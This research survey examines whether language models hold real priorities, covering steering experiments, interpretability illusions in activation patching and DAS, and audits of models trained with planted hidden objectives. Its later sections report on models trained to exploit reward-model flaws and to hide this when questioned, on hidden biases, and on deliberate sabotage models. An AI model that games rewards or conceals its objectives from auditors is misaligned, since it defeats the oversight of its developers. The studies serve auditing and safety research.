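In OLMo, random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser also built vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these vectors changed the choice less than the valence vectors did.

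Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect in every model that had shown one. A vector that only made a zone's name more prominent should have made the model name that zone in answer to both questions. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "avoid" results and averaged them with the results from the other question, valence had a larger effect in all seven models than the strongest of 24 random directions.

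Most models could repeat their descriptions about equally well at every steering dose, which suggests that the effect did not come from damage to their memory of what they had written. Gemma and Mistral, however, got worse at high doses. The effect also remained when each turn contained only the zone's label and an empty reply, so it did not require descriptions.

At full strength, Berg and Kaiser's vector was between 15% and 70% as long as a typical activation, much longer than in Gilg and colleagues' main experiment. But in the three models that Berg and Kaiser tested at lower strengths, they still detected an effect at one thirty-second of full strength.

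Choosing between zones is also simpler than acting on a value-like priority. The experimenters attached a value to a meaningless label, and the model gave up nothing by choosing it. The experiment therefore shows how a state can influence a choice, but not what the model values or how it would resolve a conflict. Berg and Kaiser suggest extending the design to choices between real tasks.

### When the effect appears in training

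OLMo-2-32B is available at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the final version after further reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. Berg and Kaiser gave all four versions the same 80 conversations, which the final version had written while being steered.

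Both channels were weak in the base model. They grew somewhat with supervised fine-tuning and reached about their final strength with DPO. The valence vector hardly changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.995 between any two stages. Berg and Kaiser conclude that DPO taught the model to use an existing representation of valence when it chooses.

A base model may not treat the last message as a question to answer, which could also make both channels look weak. The result fits the persona selection account, in which post-training reuses representations the model formed while learning to predict text. But an agent behind the personas could reuse them too, so the comparison does little to decide between the two accounts.

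### Removing an imposed state

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo tools for controlling its own steering. They told the model it was in a technical configuration session and steered it for two turns so that it could observe the effect on its replies. The model then had eight opportunities to use a tool that applied the same vector or another tool that cleared it. From the second opportunity on, the steering was active unless the model changed it.

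The model cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength on about 21%. It cleared positive steering on 4 to 5% of turns and random-direction steering on about 7%. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had no personal experiences while calling the tool that cleared the negative steering.

The model showed no clear tendency to seek positive steering. At the first opportunity, when no steering was active, it applied the positive vector in 13.5% of conversations. The rate was 6.5% when the tool applied a random vector, but 10% in conversations where the model had not been steered. The difference between 13.5% and 10% could easily be due to chance.

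The model may have removed the negative vector more often because the vector directly made a word like "reset" more likely, as a description of a malfunction might, rather than because the model was trying to escape a bad state. The steering was active while the model decided whether to clear it. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) describes a similar test in which a steered model could press a button to remove a pain-related vector, but doing so reduced its performance on a task. The title of a replication of that test, *Steering, not relief-seeking*, refers to the same alternative explanation. Berg and Kaiser's version also does not separate the text channel from the hidden-state channel, and they ran it on only one model.

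### When somebody else visits

In the main experiments, the model itself visits the zones. If its later choice depends on a record of how it fared there, the effect should shrink when the visitor is somebody else. Berg and Kaiser therefore rewrote the conversations so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered only while the model processed the descriptions of her visits. In a second version, Maya and the model each visited both zones in the same conversation. The table gives the effect of steering Maya's visits on the model's own choice, divided by the effect of steering the model's visits:

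| Model | Separate conversations | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | Not tested |

When the model's and Maya's visits appeared in separate conversations, who had visited made almost no difference. Other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, but no model consistently gave more weight to its own visits. When both visitors appeared together, the model's visits had somewhat more influence on its own choice, and Maya's had more influence on its prediction of her choice. In OLMo, random vectors also had more effect during the chooser's own visits, so the model may just attend more to those passages.

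Berg and Kaiser also asked the model what Sam, who had never visited either zone, would choose. Steering moved these predictions at least as much as it moved the model's own choice. They conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, whoever is choosing.

These results rule out a strongly self-centred explanation, at least for the models tested. The hidden effect does not depend on the model representing the good or bad state as its own. Learning that "Zone K7 is pleasant" would produce nearly the same choices, which weakens the case that the main experiment shows the model has a stake in its own condition.

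The experiments do not show that the state is only a property of the zone. With no information about Sam's tastes, the model may predict his choice from its own preference, as people often do with strangers. If so, a preference of the persona or the network would also change the predictions about Sam. The experiments also did not change the persona that was choosing, so they cannot distinguish the network's priority from the Assistant's.

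Some other state might also be specific to the model. The direction that *The Pain Axis* extracted from 25 open models responded to harm aimed at the model but not to harm aimed at the user. Berg and Kaiser still consider it unknown whether any representation of valence belongs only to the model, and they leave open whether any experience accompanies these states.

One way to test the property reading would be to describe Sam as somebody who seeks out frightening places. If negative steering marks a zone as frightening, the model should predict that Sam will choose it. If it marks the zone as one to avoid, the model should predict that he will stay away like everybody else.

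## Whether an intervention uses the model's natural mechanism

A privacy vector that makes the office assistant withhold Ruth's desk number may work by strengthening the state that normally leads to refusals. It may instead activate neurons that no real request activates and that happen to raise the logit of "Sorry". Only the first case would be evidence of a priority for privacy.

The second case involves an off-distribution activation, an internal state that an intervention produces but ordinary inputs would not.

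### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can produce such a state even when it combines activations from two ordinary runs. To adapt their example, suppose one component of the office assistant outputs two numbers, $(x, y)$. $x$ is −1 when the user asks for private information and +1 when he asks for public information, but it has no effect on later layers. A change in $y$ would affect later layers, but $y$ is 0 on every ordinary request. Makelov and colleagues call the $x$ direction causally disconnected and the $y$ direction dormant.

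The assistant makes its decision through another component, which contributes $r$ to the logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure":

$$\mathrm{LD} = r - 4y$$

Let $r$ be +3 for Ruth's home address and −2 for her desk number. An experimenter now patches from the home-address run (A) into the desk-number run (B), but only along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along one direction of length 1 gives

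$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

With $a_A = (-1, 0)$ and $a_B = (1, 0)$, the bracket is $-\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is $(1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$. The logit difference rises from −2 to +2, and the assistant refuses to give the desk number.

| Copied from the home-address run | Patched activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ only | $(-1, 0)$ | −2 |
| $y$ only | $(1, 0)$ | −2 |
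| Both | $(-1, 0)$ | −2 |
| The diagonal | $(0, -1)$ | +2 |

The diagonal patch used the difference in $x$, which has no effect, to give $y$ a value that no request produces. Copying the whole component does nothing, so an experimenter who also tried that would have reason to be suspicious of the diagonal patch's result.

### Searching for a variable

Few people would pick the diagonal by hand, but an automated search for patches that produce the right output could easily find it. The best-known search of this kind is distributed alignment search (DAS). It comes from work on causal abstraction, in which researchers test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm by checking whether matching changes to the network and the algorithm have matching effects.

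For example, the algorithm could be the earlier formula for weighing benefit against harm, $s = b - kh$, with $k = 2$ and disclosure whenever $s$ is positive. One request has $b = 3$ and $h = 1$, so $s = 1$ and the algorithm discloses. Replacing its harm value with $h = 2$ from a second request gives $s = 3 - 4 = -1$, so the algorithm refuses. If a subspace of the network's activations represents harm, copying the activations in that subspace from the second request into the first should make the network refuse too.

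DAS looks for the subspace by learning a matrix $R$ that rotates the activations. It then swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

$$\hat{x} = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,x_{\text{first}} + D\,R\,x_{\text{second}}\big)$$

The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates that should hold the variable, and $I - D$ keeps the rest. Training adjusts $R$ to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the two outputs match. The procedure does not require the network to use the subspace on ordinary inputs.

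### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 small with sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, in which the model must name the person who receives something. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and patched it between sentences that give the names in opposite orders. A successful patch should make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

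| Location | DAS direction | Only the part that later computation reads | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP results look like the two-dimensional example. This MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and compresses them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the wide layer have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output eliminated most of the patching effect, and patching the whole layer slightly favoured the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

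In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks. The middle column there uses the part that three attention heads can read, because earlier work had found that those heads use the signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything the model has computed so far at a token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that token.

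Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs between two communicating components. Such directions may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not found them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated these edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the intervention had almost no effect.

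In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They agree that the geometry is common but consider it an ordinary fact about networks, because activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores and so even a correct direction will usually have an ignored part. They also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they count as failing to find anything. Their own work on another model reached about 85%.

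Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about accuracy. Several components carry the signal, so a patch to one of them that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. But the best evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use this direction is that patching the whole MLP had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but the result with random weights makes this less likely.

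Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides agree that the third value carries the signal. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After removing the ignored part of that direction, Wu and colleagues get only 1.8, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

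However, their calculation uses a shortened vector, and the patching formula requires one of length 1. Rescaling the vector restores the output to 5. The misleading direction passes the test too, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves that same direction in both cases, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

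### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with arbitrarily complex invertible maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. Their other assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all information about the input and be able to lead to every output, and the network must be large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

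This result is possible because the activations of a layer that preserves all information about the input identify that input exactly. A flexible enough map can use those activations to compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can output an activation that makes the later layers produce whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

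In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps reached almost perfect accuracy on sentences like those about John and Mary, although the language models had random weights and could not do the task. On a task about whether pairs of items were equal, linear maps fitted much worse in a small network's third layer than in its first two, but flexible maps fitted nearly perfectly in all three.

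Restricting the map makes the claim somewhat informative again. With linear maps, the fit improved during training roughly as the model learned the task. But this restriction depends on the assumption that the network represents the variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task.

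Testing on new kinds of input is another useful restriction. One learned map stopped working when the test sentences contained names absent from training. For the office assistant, researchers could fit a map for harm on requests for addresses and test it on requests for medical records or salaries. As with probes, they should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

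### Leaving the natural distribution

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested whether common intervention methods produce unnatural activations. They replicated one experiment each with mean-difference patching, a sparse autoencoder and DAS. In all three, the changed activations differed from ordinary ones more than samples of ordinary activations differed from each other. This shows that the problem is not specific to one method, but three examples are too few to show how often it occurs.

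They also prove that swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations in almost any network. For example, if the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same problem occurs with every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

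The unnatural part of an intervention is harmless for most purposes if later layers ignore it. It may also be harmless if they respond only to a value's sign and the intervention doesn't change that sign. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

In an example from Grant and colleagues with three hidden units, ordinary class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. Adding the mean difference between the classes makes the network classify two class B inputs as A. One is reclassified through the first unit, as a real member of class A could be, while the other activates only the third. A mean-difference steering vector can therefore use the natural mechanism on one input and a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate on another.

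A hidden pathway can also have delayed effects. In an extension of this example, the intervention produces the expected class until another input rises above 0.75, at which point the network switches to a third class. Without the intervention, the network would not switch until that input reached 1. Testing an intervention in only a few contexts can easily miss this effect.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from bypassing the model's natural mechanism depends on the claim being made. A developer who only wants to stop the office assistant from leaking addresses may not care how a steering vector achieves this, but a researcher who claims to have found the assistant's priority for privacy has to care.

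As a partial remedy, they added a term to the DAS training objective that pulls the changed activations towards the average of natural activations that have the same values for the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the changed activations more natural without reducing accuracy. They caution that keeping activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

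### Pathways planted on purpose

In a real network, researchers usually don't know which interventions succeed for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after sentences about kings and queens.

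A planted unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

from the activations $x$ in a later layer. Liu and Chen set $b$ above the largest value that $u \cdot x$ reached on any of the test prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of them, and the model behaves as before. An intervention can push $u \cdot x$ above $b$, and the unit then affects the answer. If an intervention produces the intended answer but the answer flips when they switch the planted units off, it has succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

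They compared several ways to recognise these cases. One measures how far the changed activation is from the nearest ordinary one. Another, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the later layers. It reruns the intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $\mathrm{LD}_{\text{range}}$ the one with this restriction, the score is

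$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{range}})\big)}{\text{median ordinary } |\mathrm{LD}|}$$

A score of 1 means that unusual activity in single neurons made a contribution to the decision as large as a typical ordinary margin. A third method first moves each later layer's activations towards similar ordinary ones, so it can also detect unusual combinations of activity across neurons. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two tasks (random guessing gives 0.5).

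| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest ordinary activation | Neurons kept in range | Activations moved towards ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, each within its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from ordinary activations was often worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the activations behind wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to ordinary ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the natural mechanism often takes a larger push.

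The high scores in the first three rows are less impressive than they look, since the test detects the kind of activity that these pathways produce. Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. The last row is the harder test, and keeping neurons in range scored only 0.39 to 0.70 there on the three larger models. Moving activations towards ordinary ones worked better in most cases, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B no method was reliably better than guessing.

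DAS tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, it relied mainly on the first three kinds of planted pathway in 81 to 100% of its successes with them. Even when Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carry the genuine signal, DAS still changed some answers, mostly through planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the planted pathways' share of unrestricted DAS successes from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

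These pathways were artificial, so Liu and Chen also tested the original models. For standard patching, mean-difference vectors and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1. DAS sometimes succeeded even when they barred it from using the direction it had found before and the main direction in which activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 such successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably spans more than the two directions they removed.

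Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on "is" and "are" had a score above 1, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. All of them came from interventions on the last token at layer 20. They may be natural examples of the problem, but Liu and Chen can't confirm this. Restricting neurons could also have made later layers compensate, which would distort the score.

The test can miss hidden pathways, which weakens the good results for the other models. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes with the first three kinds but at most 2.6% with the fourth. The original models could therefore contain many hidden pathways that use unusual combinations of neurons. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss pathways at other positions.

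### Many vectors with the same effect

A steering vector could also work through the natural mechanism without being the only vector that does so. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can never determine which vector is the right one. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each activation. For weak steering with strength $\alpha$, the logits are approximately

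$$o(x + \alpha v) \approx o(x) + \alpha J v$$

The null space of $J$ contains every vector $v_0$ for which $J v_0 = 0$. Adding such a vector changes nothing, because

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$.

The algebra is correct, but it requires the null space to contain a nonzero vector. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ would have to be in the null space for every prompt. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component, and found none. More plausibly, many directions affect the outputs that researchers measure only a little.

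Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most of the activation space has no effect on the outputs, but they base this on how activations vary over 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so almost all of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would seem inactive regardless of how the later layers worked. And a direction in which activations don't vary may still affect the output, as the dormant direction $y$ does in the two-dimensional example.

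Their main experiment used steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting text for the trait. Adding the random vector changed the scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. The random vectors had length 1, so they could hardly have mattered if the steering vectors were much longer. The original steering vector was also still fully present, so the experiment doesn't show that a different direction could replace it.

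A second experiment did use random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, and measured how far the logits moved. Adding the random vector to the steering vector moved the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering alone had in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama. The vectors with and without the random part therefore clearly had different effects on the logits, even if the trait scores stayed similar.

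Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding a random one did. This difference is expected from the geometry. Two vectors of equal length at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so if the logits responded equally to every direction, adding the random vector would have about $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ times the effect of substituting it for the steering vector. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

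The paper also compares steering vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but produced similar scores. Two vectors that both had little effect on sentiment would also produce similar scores. The experiments show that a trait score is too coarse to identify a vector, but they don't show that the model's full outputs are too coarse.

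### What this means for a preference direction

A dormant pathway could explain both why Gilg and colleagues' preference vector predicts Gemma's choices and why adding it changes them. In the two-dimensional example, a probe along the diagonal separates private from public requests perfectly, and steering along it changes the reply. The prediction comes from $x$ and the steering effect from $y$, and the assistant uses neither to decide. Random directions did not steer Gemma, which shows that the effect is specific to the vector, but a dormant pathway can be just as specific.

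The vector's position in the residual stream makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Gilg and colleagues steered at the tokens that described the tasks, and attention may have copied information from those tokens to later ones before the intervention. A useful further test would swap the vector's readout between two real tasks, instead of adding to it, and compare the result with swapping the whole activation. If only the swap along the vector changed the choice, that swap would probably be exploiting a dormant pathway.

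Gilg and colleagues needed only weak steering to change Gemma's choice, but even weak steering might work through the wrong mechanism, since Liu and Chen found that activations close to ordinary ones can still trigger it. To test this, researchers could record the range of activity in each of Gemma's later neurons when it chooses the first task without steering, then keep each neuron within its range during steering. If the choice still changed, unusual activity in single neurons would not be the explanation. This check matters more for the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Sofroniew and colleagues steered much more strongly.

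Even if the vector passes, its exact direction may not matter much. Adding a component to the vector that later layers don't use wouldn't change its steering effect but could change its readout, so successful steering can't confirm that a probe has the right weights. Probes at right angles to the vector also predicted preferences on familiar topics, so a claim about a subspace containing the vector would be easier to defend than a claim that this one vector is Gemma's preference.

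To show that the office assistant weighs harm against benefit, researchers would need more than a preference vector. They would have to find separate subspaces for harm and benefit, using linear maps or other maps of limited flexibility. Swapping the activations in either subspace between requests should then change the reply as $s = b - kh$ predicts, including for kinds of personal information they did not use to find the subspaces.

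## Whether training created the priority

Suppose researchers find such subspaces for harm and benefit in the office assistant, and swapping them changes its replies as predicted. The assistant would then have a priority for privacy that drives its choices, but that priority need not come from its developers' training. The maze agent must have learned to head for the top-right corner from its training in mazes, but a language model has processed an enormous amount of human writing before anybody rewards it for protecting privacy, and it could have picked up the priority there.

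### Three possible origins

An evaluative state that drives a language model's choices could come from pretraining, from the prompt or from post-training.

Many people in pretraining texts keep secrets and disapprove of those who don't. A base model may therefore already represent disclosure as bad and use that representation when it writes as a discreet character. Butlin thinks the evaluative representations found in language models so far come more from modelling personas than from reinforcement learning in post-training. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues computed from stories about characters are an obvious candidate for representations that come from modelling personas.

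A prompt can produce such a state temporarily. The operator's confidentiality instruction might make the assistant disfavour disclosure for one conversation.

Post-training could create a state that the base model lacked. It could also connect an existing state to the model's choices, as DPO seems to have done with valence in OLMo-2. In an ideal case, three tests would separate these possibilities. The first two give the base model the same prompt as the tuned one:

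| Test | Pretraining | Prompt | Post-training created the state | Post-training connected it to choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the state in the base model | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Push the state in the base model | Choice changes | Choice changes | No change | No change |
| Delete the instruction from the tuned model's prompt | Priority remains | Priority disappears | Priority remains | Priority remains |

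In real cases, pretraining and post-training may both contribute to a priority. In the formula $s = b - kh$, post-training might raise $k$, the weight of the harm to Ruth, from 0.5 to 2. The tests would then point to pretraining, because the base model already has the state and uses it. Finding out what post-training contributed would require measuring $k$ in both models.

### Designs that separate them

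The simplest design compares a model before and after training. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent and became more selfish in other tests, including the Dictator Game. Training presumably caused the change, but behaviour alone doesn't show how. Training may have created a preference for the model's own payoff, or made the model more likely to play a selfish character it could already play.

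Comparing saved checkpoints can show the training stage at which a state, or its effect on the model's choices, first appears. But successive stages usually differ in data, method and amount of training, so a change between two of them has several possible causes.

Varying only the training signal avoids this problem. Researchers could train two copies of the office assistant on the same requests and pairs of replies, rewarding the discreet reply in one copy and the disclosing reply in the other. If $k$ ended up higher in the first copy, the difference in reward would be the cause, because both copies processed the same text.

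Researchers can also plant an objective in a model, so they know the right answer when they test whether their methods find it.

### A model trained to please flawed reward models

In the best-known example of a planted objective, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit fictional flaws in reward models (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). For example, the reward models supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate and answers that end by recommending films.

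Training had three stages. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents, formatted like pretraining text, that described 52 such flaws. They then trained it to exploit most of them, first by fine-tuning it on responses produced with a special system prompt and then by reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained it to conceal what it was doing. The second stage turned prompted behaviour into trained behaviour, since the finished model exploited the flaws without the special prompt.

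The researchers left five flaws out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It exploited them anyway, which suggests that it had learned something general, such as doing whatever reward models favour. If it had learned only a separate habit for each of the other flaws, such as adding chocolate to recipes, it should have ignored these five.

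Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of responses, one exploiting many of the flaws and the other few. In tests with 100 prompts per flaw, DPO increased exploitation of both the five trained flaws they tested and the five held-out ones. A version fine-tuned to imitate only the high-scoring responses generalised worse to the held-out flaws. Both versions had read the same documents, so knowing about the flaws was not enough to produce the stronger generalisation.

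Generalisation is good evidence that the model didn't learn each behaviour as a separate habit, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned an objective. The model might instead have learned to act like a chatbot shaped by flawed reward models. Such a chatbot would also add chocolate to recipes and recommend films, but without ranking responses by how a reward model would score them. Researchers could test between these explanations by describing to the model a reward model that penalises chocolate and seeing whether it stops adding chocolate.

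After the final stage of training, the replica concealed the behaviour well. An automated questioner could get it to mention the flaws before this stage, but almost never afterwards. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses the same replica, reports that the replica admitted to exploiting the flaws in 0% of cases when questioned as the normal Assistant.

The original model concealed its objective less completely when it wrote in a voice other than the assistant's. It revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about the assistant. Both methods failed almost completely on the replica.

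### A feature for exploiting flaws

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues analysed the replica with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama. They ranked the autoencoder's features by total activity at the token that introduces the Assistant's reply, then examined the top 20. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether by adding a country's population in brackets, writing unnecessary decimal places or urging users to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues infer that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these behaviours.

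In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects, and also on text about machine learning. Training may therefore have given an existing direction a new use. But an autoencoder trained on the original model can describe activations only with the features it learned there, so this method was unlikely to find an entirely new direction.

The evidence for a common mechanism shows only when the feature is active. The feature might respond to text containing one of the flaws described in the documents without causing the model to produce it. To test this, researchers could remove the feature while the model answers ordinary requests. If the feature causes the exploitation, removing it should make all the flaws rarer, including the held-out ones, without changing the rest of each answer. Adding the feature should make the flaws more common.

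### Blind teams and automated auditors

In the original study, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. That study's sparse autoencoder, unlike the replication's, was trained on the synthetic documents, which may have made relevant features easier to find.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The developers had used this model while building the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

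Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to identifying the model's objective. But a data search can reveal what training rewarded without revealing anything about the model's internal states. An auditor could therefore correctly identify the objective that training rewarded even if the model had learned only a collection of habits.

The largest successor is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests or opposition to AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

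An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's guesses, up to ten, was correct. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI generate many openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that use the model's activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder confession training, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

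Some results were better. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it to the subject of regulation. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder also found relevant features about programming competitions, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. In both cases the features indicated a topic, and the agent still had to question the model to establish the behaviour.

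It is also unclear whether *AuditBench* planted priorities in the model itself or in a character it plays. The training documents described a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and during the tests a system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4 without mentioning the hidden behaviour. The model learned about the character in training, but the prompt assigned it the role. Testing the same models under a different name would show how much of the behaviour depends on the role.

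Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a clearer success. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless ones. The task was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

### Conspicuous traces of narrow training

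Planted objectives may be much easier to find than priorities from ordinary post-training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice.

They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

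$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x_{n,j}^{\text{tuned}} - x_{n,j}^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of texts. They then converted these differences into words and also used the differences as steering vectors. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model write baking instructions in response to unrelated requests.

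An AI agent with this information and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the information identified it for only 39%, even with fifty chances.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the models used the difference by patching activations from the original model into the tuned one only along the direction of $\bar{\delta}_j$.

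This made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, while control directions had almost no effect. Two of the models also became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the difference is a form of overfitting, because every fine-tuning text was about the same subject and representing that subject all the time helped the models predict those texts.

The difference is therefore causally present, and training created it, but it isn't a priority. It appears even in texts that involve no choice, and it makes the model favour a topic rather than one option over another. An auditor who finds it learns what the fine-tuning data were about.

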